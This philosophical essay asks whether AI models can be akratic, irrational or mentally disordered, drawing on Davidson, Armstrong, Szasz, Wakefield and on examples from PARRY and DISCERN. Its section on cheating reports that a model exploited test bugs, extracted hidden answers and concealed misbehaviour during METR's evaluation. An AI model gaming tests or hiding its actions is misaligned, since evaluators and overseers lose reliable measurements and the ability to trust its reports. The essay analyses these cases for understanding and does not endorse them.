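On Davidson's account, akrasia would require the model to judge that it should write 24, accept that it ought to follow its judgement, and still write 48 intentionally, so a conflict between two answers is not enough.

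If the model can make judgements at all, we have fairly good evidence that it judged 24 to be correct. It derived that answer by valid steps, checked it, and treated 48 as a mistake. Mythos Preview's empty answers suggest that such a judgement can affect what a model submits as well as its commentary. When that model couldn't produce the right word, it left the answer blank and so avoided submitting the wrong one.

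The evidence that it wrote 48 intentionally is much weaker. Davidson's man on the tram goes back to the branch on purpose and could say what was good about doing so. The model mentioned nothing in favour of 48, and for most of the transcript it described itself as failing to write 24. Anthropic's description of thrashing, in which a model "intends" one word and outputs another, also implies that the output was not intended.

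Opus 4.6 would have had a motive to write 48 if it had expected the grader to give credit for that answer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 often reason about being graded, sometimes without writing that reasoning down. But a reward in training can strengthen a habit without making the model expect a reward, and the published analysis of the triangle transcript contains no sign that Opus 4.6 expected one.

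The end of the transcript is a better candidate for akrasia. The model proposed to accept 48 and move on, then wrote in capitals that it was going to type 48. Its motive could have been to be done with the task. In the same review of training, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes avoided tedious work, such as counting many items by hand.

However, the announcement may have been a prediction rather than a statement of intention, as when someone who has lost his balance says he is going to fall. If the model did decide to give up, it may have concluded that further attempts were useless. It would then have followed its judgement about what to do, even though it still thought the area was 24. It would have been akratic if it had thought it best, all things considered, to try again or warn the reader, and had intentionally done neither.

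### An alien force or a divided mind

The model's talk of demons fits the Medea Principle, which attributes apparent akrasia to an alien force. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 before its release, the model similarly described thrashing as knowing what is right while "feeling pulled by a force you can't control", and called this a candidate for genuinely bad experience.

Neither statement is strong evidence of such a force. People joke that their fingers are possessed when they keep mistyping a word, and a model trained on their text can repeat the joke. The interviews took place in separate conversations, so the model was not remembering the training episode. In at least one interview, Anthropic had shown the model a draft of the system card.

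An alien force and a memorised habit would produce the same behaviour, so the disagreement is about whether the habit belongs to the agent. The habit seems like an intrusion because it came from somebody else's labelling mistake, but coming from training can't make it alien, since training also gave the model its ability to multiply −12 by −2. A better reason to call it alien would be that it does not respond to evidence, whereas the model's arithmetic does. In that case, calling the habit an "alien force" would mean only that reasoning can't stop it.

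Davidson's divided mind makes a stronger claim, because each part needs beliefs and desires that support one another. The steps leading to 24 have some of this structure, since the equation supports the multiplication and the check confirms the result. For 48, researchers have identified one feature that makes the number more likely. They have not found any beliefs about the triangle from which 48 would follow, or a goal that writing 48 would serve. On this evidence, the feature is not a part of a mind in Davidson's sense.

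The oracle's description hints that the model recognised the problem and recalled that its standard answer was 48. If so, the model was like a student who calculates 24 but remembers seeing 48 at the back of her textbook. She has some evidence for each answer and should ask whether she or the book is more likely to be wrong. That would be an ordinary conflict of evidence, which doesn't require a divided mind. In the published excerpts, though, the model never mentions a remembered answer.

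A memorised habit is therefore the best-supported explanation. If the habit affected only the model's choice of words, writing 48 was no more irrational than a tic. Davidson also thought it irrational to keep a belief despite accepting evidence against it. A final response that gives 48 just after deriving 24 could be an example, depending on what the model took the area to be when it wrote that response. If it took the area to be 24 but could not write the number, it was like a person who knows the right word but cannot say it. If it accepted the derivation and still took the area to be 48, it was irrational in Davidson's sense, provided that it has beliefs.

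### Stating the right choice and taking another

Models can also depart from their written conclusions without a memorised answer and without complaint. Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024, on a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payments. A good player has to try options it knows little about, in case one of them pays better. A standard rule scores each option $a$ by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average payment so far:

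$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the average payment from option $a$, $n_a$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. Suppose option A has paid 0.6 on average over 40 tries and option B has paid 0.5 on average over 2 tries. Their scores are about 1.03 and 2.43, so the player should choose B. A greedy player would stay with A because it has the higher average so far.

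Schmied and colleagues asked the model to calculate scores of this kind and act on them. Its written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But even when the reasoning was correct, the model chose the option the rule recommended in only 21% of cases and the greedy option in 58%.

This case is closer to akrasia than the triangle case because the greedy option has something in its favour. It has produced high rewards, just as going back to the branch would have removed a danger. But it is also further from akrasia, because the experimenters supplied the rule and the model may have carried out the calculation as an exercise while a separate learned tendency determined its choice. If so, the written conclusion was not a judgement about what to do. Researchers could test this by editing the conclusion to recommend a different option and seeing whether the choice changes with it.

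Schmied and colleagues found that further training with rewards narrowed the gap, which suggests that models have to learn to act on their written reasoning. The study's percentages are for an older model and may not apply to current ones.

A model's stated preferences can similarly differ from its choices. Eleos AI Research, which independently assessed Mythos Preview's possible welfare, found that the model was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred. Among harmless tasks, however, these reports only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. This would be akrasia if the model judged the creative task better at the moment of choosing and intentionally took the simple one. Alternatively, its reports may have been inaccurate, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it had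 added 36 and 59.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether the "say 48" feature caused the wrong answer by suppressing it and, as a control, suppressing random directions instead. Anthropic used random directions as a control in another experiment on Opus 4.6, about the model's awareness of being tested. If the model wrote 24 and stopped thrashing only when the feature was suppressed, the feature was a cause of the error. This result would not establish whether the error was a habit, akrasia or the work of a divided mind, since the feature could play a causal role in all three.

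The wrong answer, 48, is exactly twice the right one, so the model may have skipped the halving step in calculating the triangle's area, a common mistake, rather than memorised a number. Changing the measurements in the problem would test this. If the new area is 30, a model that skips the halving step again should write 60, whereas one with a memorised answer should still write 48, as long as the changed problem still triggers that answer.

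Three other changes could help to separate habit, akrasia and a divided mind.

| Change | Memorised habit | Akrasia | Divided mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the area in binary | Error becomes less common | Error remains common | Error remains common |
| Ask for three times the area | Usually 72 | Usually 72 | Sometimes 144 |
| Tell the model that 48 will earn no credit | Little change | Error becomes less common if credit was the motive | Depends on the goals of the part that favours 48 |

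These predictions are rough. A habit might extend to other ways of writing 48, for example, and an akratic model might have a motive other than credit. The question about three times the area is the most useful because it tests whether the number affects the model's reasoning. If the model answered 144, the stored 48 would be functioning like a belief about the triangle. To show that the stored 48 belonged to a separate part of a mind, researchers would also have to find other beliefs and goals that supported it. None of these tests could distinguish an alien force from a memorised habit, because both explanations predict the same results.

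## Telling irrationality from unusual goals

When two explanations predict the same results, watching the machine will not tell us which is true. This problem is especially serious when judging whether an agent is irrational, because an agent that seems to fail at one goal may be succeeding at another. A chess program that gives away its queen looks incompetent, but its programmer may have built it to let children win.

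### Planners and rewards

AI researchers ran into this problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. The usual methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could learn a person's goals and mistakes at the same time.

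They treat behaviour as the product of two things. A reward function $R$ gives a value to every action in every situation. A planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, which states what the agent does in each situation. All of the agent's rationality and irrationality is in the planner. An observer sees only the policy, and a planner and a reward function fit it if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

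Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. More observation would not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

The smallest case is an agent that can pick A or B and always picks B.

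| Interpretation | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, prefers B | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Perverse, prefers A | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Wired to pick B | 0 | 0 | Picks B whatever the rewards |

Suppose we try to tell irrationality from an unusual goal by offering an agent money to pick A, and it still picks B. It may like B more than money, it may want the money but perversely avoid it, or it may be wired so that money doesn't affect its choice. An assistant choosing for the agent could lose everything at stake if it made a fixed choice, but would lose half on average if it flipped a coin. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one.

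### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

A program that reproduced one person's whole policy would be very long, but a few extra lines would turn it into any of the three interpretations. The wired one needs a planner that ignores rewards. The rational one needs a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that picks the highest reward. The perverse one is the rational one with a minus sign added to both the planner and the reward function. No other pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy can be much simpler, because applying the planner to the reward function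 produces the policy.

Sensible explanations have the same problem. Suppose Maria wants to be healthy and pursues this goal well, except that she can't resist cake. If we reverse both her reward function and her planner, we get a Maria who wants to be ill but is so irrational that she eats vegetables and exercises, and acts on her wish only when there is cake. The two descriptions predict the same behavior. The second is longer by only about two minus signs, and in a programming language that recorded penalties instead of rewards, the first would be longer.

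Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complex than the three simple ones. It would have to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

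This conjecture is less secure than the proofs. A sensible account is certainly complex, but so is human behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might contain her real goals and weaknesses, much as the shortest summary of the planets' movements contains a law of gravity. Even then, simplicity would not distinguish this account from its reversed version.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One of these is Davidson's principle that we should begin by treating others as mostly rational and much like ourselves. This principle immediately rules out the perverse Maria. It is less reliable for machines, because training may have given them aims and weaknesses that no person has.

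### Reading goals from an algorithm

An engineer can also look inside a machine, but even complete knowledge of its algorithm may not reveal its goals. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes an agent that can press button 0 or button 1, while an outsider can press a third button, X. The agent's whole algorithm is to press 0 until someone presses X, then press 1 until someone presses X again, and so on until it shuts off.

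One interpretation is that the agent wants to press 0 and X overrides its wishes, like forced brain surgery. Another is that it wants to press 1 and X frees it from an annoying obligation. A third is that X changes which button gives it pleasure, so it always does what it wants. All three fit, even though there is nothing left to learn about the algorithm. Steven Byrnes, who also writes on AI safety, raised the same issue about people when he asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a brain would help. He guessed it would not, unless we also had a function that turned a snapshot of the brain into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases.

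Several readers of Armstrong's post thought he had made the problem harder than it is. One replied that the answer depends on facts missing from the example, such as whether pressing X damages the agent. Another said that ordinary behaviour rules out many interpretations. This reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich, not to stab himself, so we can reject any theory on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions, but said a great many would remain, and that adding enough information to exclude them all would amount to specifying the right answer by hand.

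Armstrong's answer is a serious objection when the goal is a complete account of human values, as his was. Deciding whether a particular failure was irrational requires much less, because we usually have only a few explanations to choose between, and internal evidence can help us choose. Suppose an engineer opens the machine that always picks B. If she finds a single instruction to output B and no stored values for either option, which she could not have learned by watching the machine, she has good reason to call it wired.

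The engineer might instead find that the program stores 0 for A and −1 for B and picks the lower number. This could be the perverse agent, or the numbers could be something to minimize, like the distances in a route planner. She can check what else the numbers affect, as with the wishful delivery robot's stored number. If the program works harder to get things with higher numbers in all its other tasks, the numbers are probably values, and picking the lower one here is odd. This conclusion assumes that a goal should influence many choices in the same direction, which few people would dispute.

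We could likewise say that the model that kept writing 48 for a triangle's area wanted to write 48, and we couldn't disprove this from any transcript. But if the "say 48" feature affected none of its other choices, the model would be more like the wired agent than an agent with an unusual goal.

### Consistent and scattered errors

Researchers can also ask how consistent an agent's errors are. One might expect an agent with an unusual goal to miss the expected target in the same way each time, and a confused agent to miss it in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study whether AI models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being what they call a hot mess. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

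$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers spread around their average. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers four times.

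| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first always makes the same error. Averaging the letters of multiple-choice answers makes no sense, so for those questions the researchers used a version of the formula based on the probability a model gives to each option.

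Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

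In all these settings, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably more incoherent. The researchers did not investigate the mechanism, but they note that random deviations usually accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them.

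Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the step-by-step task, bias fell faster than variance as networks got larger, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

Combining several answers to one question reduced incoherence. Averaging $E$ answers divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging a 6 and a 14 gives the right answer, 10, but averaging any number of 14s gives 14. An agent that has already deleted a file cannot average that action with others, so this remedy works better for questions than for actions.

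Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal, except when training is badly specified. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and its errors would then be mostly bias.

RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would be almost completely incoherent even though it was nearly always right, while a rock would be perfectly coherent. He also thought that most of the experiments showed incoherence falling or staying the same as models grew. The paper's team accepted in a reply that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more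 exact name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts. It argues that a short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. The correlation would remain, but it would be weaker evidence about the models.

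### Why random error is not yet irrationality

An agent can give scattered answers without being irrational. A thermometer with a loose connection gives scattered readings, and a chatbot's answers vary because the software picks tokens partly at random. Davidson's account of irrationality requires one mental state to cause another without being a reason for it, and neither case meets that requirement. A student who knows nothing about a question and guesses a different option each time has not violated any standard she accepts. Varied answers may even be sensible, as when Claude Opus 5 switched between two defensible answers to a probability problem.

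Consistent errors can be irrational. The delivery robot whose bonus raised its estimate that the bridge was open is the clearest example of wishful thinking among the robots, but its incoherence would be 0 because it would make the same mistake every time. The adder with a stuck wire has no goals, and its incoherence is also 0 because it always outputs 5 for 6 + 3. A large bias may therefore come from a wrong goal, a false belief, wishful thinking or a broken part. RobertM made the related point that the small networks' bias in the step-by-step task came from a lack of ability, not from a different goal.

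The measure also depends on what we take the agent's goal to be. If the agents in the example were aiming at 14 instead of 10, the one that always answered 14 would make no error. For the agent that answered 6, 14, 6, 14, the squared bias would rise from 0 to 16 while the variance stayed at 16, so its incoherence would fall from 1 to 0.5. If its goal were to alternate between 6 and 14, it would have made no error either. Hägele and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a clear target, such as a correct option or a set of tests that the code should pass.

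Scattered errors can still be a reason to look for irrationality. If a model gives different answers to the same question, at least one of them usually conflicts with its evidence. Researchers can then ask whether that answer came from a rounding error or from something that overrode the model's own conclusion.

### Cheating as failure or success

Testers faced this uncertainty about goals in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

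The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to get a better result. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

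METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How we count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and about 57% if we exclude the attempts where it cheated. Tasks of this length fall within the model's time horizon at the two higher rates, but not at 40%.

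METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

We can't settle what the model was trying to do by choosing one of these figures. Extracting the hidden answer was a failure if the model was trying to solve each task within the rules, but an efficient success if it was trying to pass the tests. If it misread the instructions and thought the exploit was allowed, it was merely mistaken. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so some misreading is possible. If the model judged that it ought to follow the rules but intentionally broke them for a better score, it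 was akratic.

METR also reported, based partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared, that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour. A model that hides what it has done probably represents that someone would object, so concealment in a particular run would be evidence against an innocent misreading. But it would not distinguish a model that wanted the score all along from one that acted against its own judgement, since either might try to avoid being caught.

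Researchers could learn more by changing the incentive, as Kalai and colleagues did with guessing. For example, they could tell the model that a customer would judge the code instead of the automatic tests. If the model then stopped exploiting the tests, it had probably been pursuing the score. If it continued, a habit from training would be a more likely explanation. Both conclusions assume that the model understands the change and is fairly good at achieving its goals. Someone who rejected the second assumption could still claim that the model had the goal of pleasing the customer but acted against it.

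## Whether a machine can be mad

Even if machines can be irrational, it takes a further argument to show that they can be mad. Sane people are irrational every day, as when they eat what they have resolved not to eat or believe what they would like to be true. A model that cheats on coding tests may be mistaken, acting against its own better judgment or pursuing a high score, but nobody would call it mad for any of these reasons.

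### Mad people who reason well

The English philosopher John Locke noticed in the seventeenth century that mad people often reason correctly from absurd premises. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he described a man who thinks he is a king and so expects obedience, and others who think they are made of glass and so take care not to break. People with a psychiatric diagnosis can also reason better than others on some tasks. In *Madness, rationality, and epistemic innocence*, Bortolotti cites evidence that people with schizophrenia are less prone than most to gamble when they face a sure loss.

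Dennett's remark about asylum attendants suggests another criterion for madness. When someone's behaviour surprises us, we first suppose he missed some information or wants something unusual, and we doubt his rationality only later. Dennett thought we switch to "a species of design stance" only in extreme cases. The patient in his example compulsively resists suggestions, so an attendant who wants him to eat might tell him to leave his food alone.

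People manage chatbots in much the same way. A user who sees a model stuck in a loop soon learns to open a new conversation instead of arguing. But we also take the design stance towards a jammed printer, so something isn't mad just because we take that stance towards it. Someone can also be mad without our having to take it, since we can easily predict what Locke's king will do once we know who he thinks he is. Dennett was describing how we treat some people and did not try to explain what is wrong with them.

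### Whether a disorder needs a broken part

In *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1960), the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued that there is no such thing as mental illness. He argued that conditions such as syphilis of the brain, which disturb thought and behaviour, are brain diseases, and that calling them mental only adds confusion. When people called mentally ill have no such disease, he argued, they have "problems in living", which are conflicts about how to live. In *The myth of mental illness 50 years later*, Szasz described so-called mental illnesses as behaviours that disturb or disorient other people or the self.

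Szasz supported this with an argument about symptoms. If a man says that communists are persecuting him, a psychiatrist will count this as a symptom only if she thinks that they aren't. She has to compare his beliefs with her own and with those of their society. We can define a healthy body by its anatomy and physiology, but the standard for a healthy mind is social, ethical or legal.

On Szasz's view, a machine with a faulty chip needs a repair and has no mental illness. A model that gives hostile answers on working servers isn't ill either, because it has no broken part, only behavior that people object to. Szasz also asked whose agent the psychiatrist is, since the patient, the family or a court may be paying. Engineers who correct a chatbot usually work for the company that sells it. When a model refuses a lawful but unpleasant request, the company, the customer and a bystander may disagree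 about whether it is faulty.

Szasz's argument resembles the exclusion argument, because in both a physical cause is supposed to make the mental description redundant. Szasz also recognized only two possibilities, a damaged organ or a dispute about values. The philosopher David Papineau illustrated a third with an example from computing. Two people use the same version of Microsoft Word, one on a PC and the other on a Macintosh, and a bug deletes any passage they try to double-space. The circuits of both computers work properly, so the fault is in the program. Papineau and others argued that a mind can likewise have a real disorder while the brain is healthy.

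Fagerberg (2022), in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs*, replies that the comparison with software fails for people. Natural selection favoured brains partly because of the mental abilities they provide, so a brain that fails to provide one of them is itself malfunctioning. Nobody selects a computer's circuits for their ability to double-space text. Jurjako (2024), in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, likewise points out that evolution did not design the brain first and install the mind separately.

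However, Fagerberg's argument does not show that a disordered mind in a computer would require faulty hardware. A graphics chip can run any network that fits on it, and its makers did not design it to recognise Andrej Karpathy's name. So if a trained network has a mind, that mind could be disordered even though the hardware passes every test.

### Dysfunction and harm

The American scholar Jerome Wakefield, whose theory is among the most influential in this field, defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction occurs when an internal mechanism fails to perform its natural function, which is the effect that explains why natural selection produced the mechanism. It is a disorder only if it also harms the person. Wakefield thinks the dysfunction is a matter of fact, whereas the harm depends on social values.

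One of Wakefield's examples is imprinting, in which a gosling becomes attached to a moving thing it sees soon after hatching, normally its mother. If it sees a fox instead, it follows the fox and soon dies. Wakefield holds that the gosling's neurons are all working as they should and that the fault lies in what the stored image represents. Jurjako notes that one could dispute whether this is a dysfunction, since a person in space without a spacesuit can't breathe even though her lungs are fine. Wakefield answers that imprinting on a fox irreversibly disrupts the gosling's development, so the problem is now inside the gosling.

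We could apply this theory to a language model by substituting training for natural selection. A mechanism's function would then be the effect that led the training algorithm to strengthen it. The attention sink resembles the lungs in space, because it works on ordinary text and fails when someone fills the page with "poem". The model that kept writing 48 looks more like the gosling, since a wrong label had a lasting effect on it. But evolution selected imprinting because it attached goslings to their mothers, and the attachment to the fox came later. In the model, training produced both the ability to store answers and the wrong answer. Training rewarded the habit of writing 48, so the habit does what it was selected to do. One could reply that training favoured the general ability to store answers because most of those answers were right. However, the training algorithm rewards agreement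 with the label whether or not the label is true.

Harm is a bigger obstacle. For Wakefield, a disorder must harm the one who has it, but a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug harms its user. Unless things can go well or badly for the chatbot itself, it can't have a disorder in his sense. Papineau requires only that a dysfunction be in some way incapacitating. A machine without interests can meet that requirement, but so can an ordinary broken machine, such as a lift stuck between floors.

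### Reasons and brute causes together

The philosopher George Graham connects mental disorder more closely with rationality. In his view, any decent life requires certain mental capacities, such as forming goals, making choices and committing oneself emotionally. A disorder arises when a mixture of reasons and brute causes "gums up" these capacities. In a review of Graham's 2009 book *The Disordered Mind*, published under the same title, Murphy and Smart report that he does not count wishful thinking as a disorder, because its causes are desires and not mechanical processes. The delivery robot whose bonus raised its estimate that the bridge was open would therefore be irrational but not mad.

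A different robot comes closer to Graham's idea. Suppose a damaged memory cell keeps it 95% confident that the bridge is open, whatever its camera shows. The robot concludes that the barrier must be a painted picture, and that other robots warn it away because they want its bonus. Physical damage causes the premise, but the robot defends it by elaborate reasoning, as Locke's glass men did. If the robot has beliefs, this one is a good candidate for a delusion. Replacing the memory cell might cure it, but that would not show that the robot's theory about the others had been sensible.

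Graham's account has problems even when applied to people. Murphy and Smart point out that illiteracy also makes it harder to live well but is not a disease, and that someone who keeps missing deadlines may just be absent-minded. Depression may sometimes have only chemical causes, and would then lack the mixture of reasons and mechanisms that Graham seems to require. They also question his sharp division between the two. A system that processes information can be described in both ways, so it can malfunction without any anatomical damage. This suggestion suits neural networks, but it still requires a standard of proper functioning. Graham based his on what every human being needs, and nobody has an equivalent list for machines.

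### Three robots with nothing wrong with them

*Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?* (Ashrafian, 2016) describes an imaginary case that shows how these theories diverge. After a battle, five military robots report that they can't go on fighting, three of which are described in detail. Robot A complains of a lack of energy although its battery is normal, criticises itself, and considers destroying itself. Robot B avoids anything that resembles combat, keeps adjusting the temperature and humidity around it although its makers built it for all conditions, and asks to see a priest. Robot C can no longer work in a team and perceives commands that nobody has given. Engineers find no fault in any of the robots. Someone then happens to run a diagnostic system meant for humans, and it returns diagnoses of depression, anxiety with post-traumatic stress, and psychosis.

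Ashrafian reads Szasz as implying that the robots are not ill, because nothing material has changed and their behaviour looks like a choice. Ashrafian replies that the tests may have missed a material change, or that such tests may be the wrong way to examine a mind. The first reply is very plausible if the robots run on trained networks. Ordinary diagnostics check whether the hardware and software meet their specifications, so they would miss a learned failure. The engineers would need to look for a state in Robot C that represents a command, find what activates it, and test whether suppressing it stops the reports.

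They would also have to consider imitation. A robot trained on soldiers' memoirs might produce the words of a traumatised veteran after a battle because those words usually come next in such stories. Robot A's report of exhaustion would be more convincing if the exhaustion also affected its performance on tasks that no story associates with depression.

Ashrafian claims that only conscious things can be mentally ill, and that any conscious thing must be capable of mental illness. He sees a risk of circularity in arguing that robots can be ill because they are conscious and must be conscious because they are ill, so he treats consciousness as the condition for illness and not the reverse. Yet he also suggests that diagnosing mental illness in an AI may be a way to confirm that it is conscious. That inference is valid if only conscious things can be mentally ill, but no one could make the diagnosis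 from behaviour without first settling whether the AI was conscious.

It is also doubtful that every mental disorder requires consciousness. Graham counts a capacity as mental if it involves states that are conscious or that are about something, and Wakefield also mentions both kinds of state. An unconscious robot, such as the one with the damaged memory cell, might then have a disorder of belief. Ashrafian's claim is more persuasive for depression, because despair seems to require something that feels it. The panic feature in Claude Opus 4.6 showed that a label on an internal state cannot establish whether anything is felt.

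Ashrafian argues that if the robots were conscious, people would owe them treatment. The obvious treatment, rewriting the software, might be wrong because it could irreversibly change the individual it was supposed to help.

### A program that imitated paranoia

Researchers have also built machines to behave as if they were disturbed. In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, developed PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient in typed interviews. Its character was a 28-year-old post office clerk who had quarrelled with a bookmaker and believed that the Mafia was after him. The program kept scores for fear, anger and mistrust. It searched each question for threats, insults and sensitive topics, adjusted the scores to match, and used them to choose a reply. A harmless question about horses could lead the conversation to gambling and then to the Mafia.

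Colby and his colleagues had psychiatrists interview PARRY and real paranoid patients by teletype. They then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked them to pick out the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 chose correctly. A group of computer scientists did no better, with 32 correct out of 67.

These readers could not ask their own questions, and a suspicious character gave PARRY an advantage. When it failed to understand a question and changed the subject, the reply could pass for a suspicious man's evasiveness. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the method in a satirical letter in 1974. He announced a model of infantile autism that ran on an electric typewriter connected to no computer. It never answered, whatever anyone typed, and Weizenbaum said this was just how an autistic patient behaves. The joke relies on a crude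 picture of autism, since many autistic people talk, but Weizenbaum was right that reproducing a patient's responses is not enough to explain a disorder.

PARRY was better than the typewriter because its scores embodied a theory of how suspicion grows during a conversation. The test could not show that the theory was true of patients, so PARRY offered a how-possibly account, which explains how suspicion could grow. PARRY simulated a paranoid person's conversation, but it did not have a disorder itself. Its suspicious replies were the correct output of Colby's rules, and outside the interview it had no beliefs about the Post Office, horses or anything else that its fear could have distorted.

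### A network that learned too much

DISCERN was a neural network that learned and retold simple stories, and its odd behaviour came from a change in how it learned. In 2011 Ralph Hoffman, Risto Miikkulainen and colleagues used it to compare explanations of schizophrenia. They taught it first-person stories about a doctor's life and separate stories about crime, then disturbed it in eight ways, each based on a hypothesis about the illness. They compared its mistakes in retelling stories with those of 37 patients and 20 healthy people.

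The disturbance that best matched the patients was "hyperlearning", in which the network learned too strongly from its errors while it stored memories. A single stored value $m$ can illustrate the idea. After an experience $x$, the value becomes

$$m + \eta\,(x - m)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $m$ is 0 after many quiet days and one alarming event has a value of 10, a learning rate of 0.1 raises $m$ to 1, while a rate of 0.9 raises it to 9. One event then outweighs everything before it. Some researchers think that excess dopamine, a chemical that helps to signal what is worth learning, has a similar effect in schizophrenia, so that trivial events seem to matter enormously. Bortolotti describes a woman to whom a doorbell ringing at noon seems to carry a special meaning.

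The overtrained network persistently confused characters from the doctor's life with characters from the crime stories. In one retelling, the first-person narrator claimed responsibility for a terrorist bombing. Nobody had written that story, whereas Colby had supplied PARRY's delusion in advance. Comparing eight mechanisms was also a stronger test than asking readers to spot a machine, because seven of them did worse.

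But DISCERN's "I" was only the narrator of some of its stories. When the network put that narrator in a gangster's place, it confused who did what in a story, and nothing suggests that it had a belief about itself. The match with patients also came from only one kind of memory task. DISCERN simulated a mechanism that may operate in schizophrenia, which is useful whether or not a network can be ill.

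### Catalogues and networks of symptoms

Researchers have recently applied psychiatric ideas to machines that were not designed to seem disturbed. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, classifies 32 kinds of AI dysfunction into seven groups, modelled on a psychiatric manual. For example, Watson and Hessami call the invention of facts "synthetic confabulation", after patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections without meaning to deceive. They use the medical language as an analogy and do not claim that the machines suffer.

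The analogy can help people describe failures consistently and notice patterns, but it is less helpful for finding causes. Claude put Thai words into English answers because of a faulty server configuration, and it answered a distressed user in Russian, probably because of bad training data. To a user, both would look like the same symptom. Classifying failures by symptom can therefore group faults that need different repairs, which was Dewhurst's complaint about the word "miscomputation". Psychiatric manuals have this weakness too, since they define most disorders by their symptoms.

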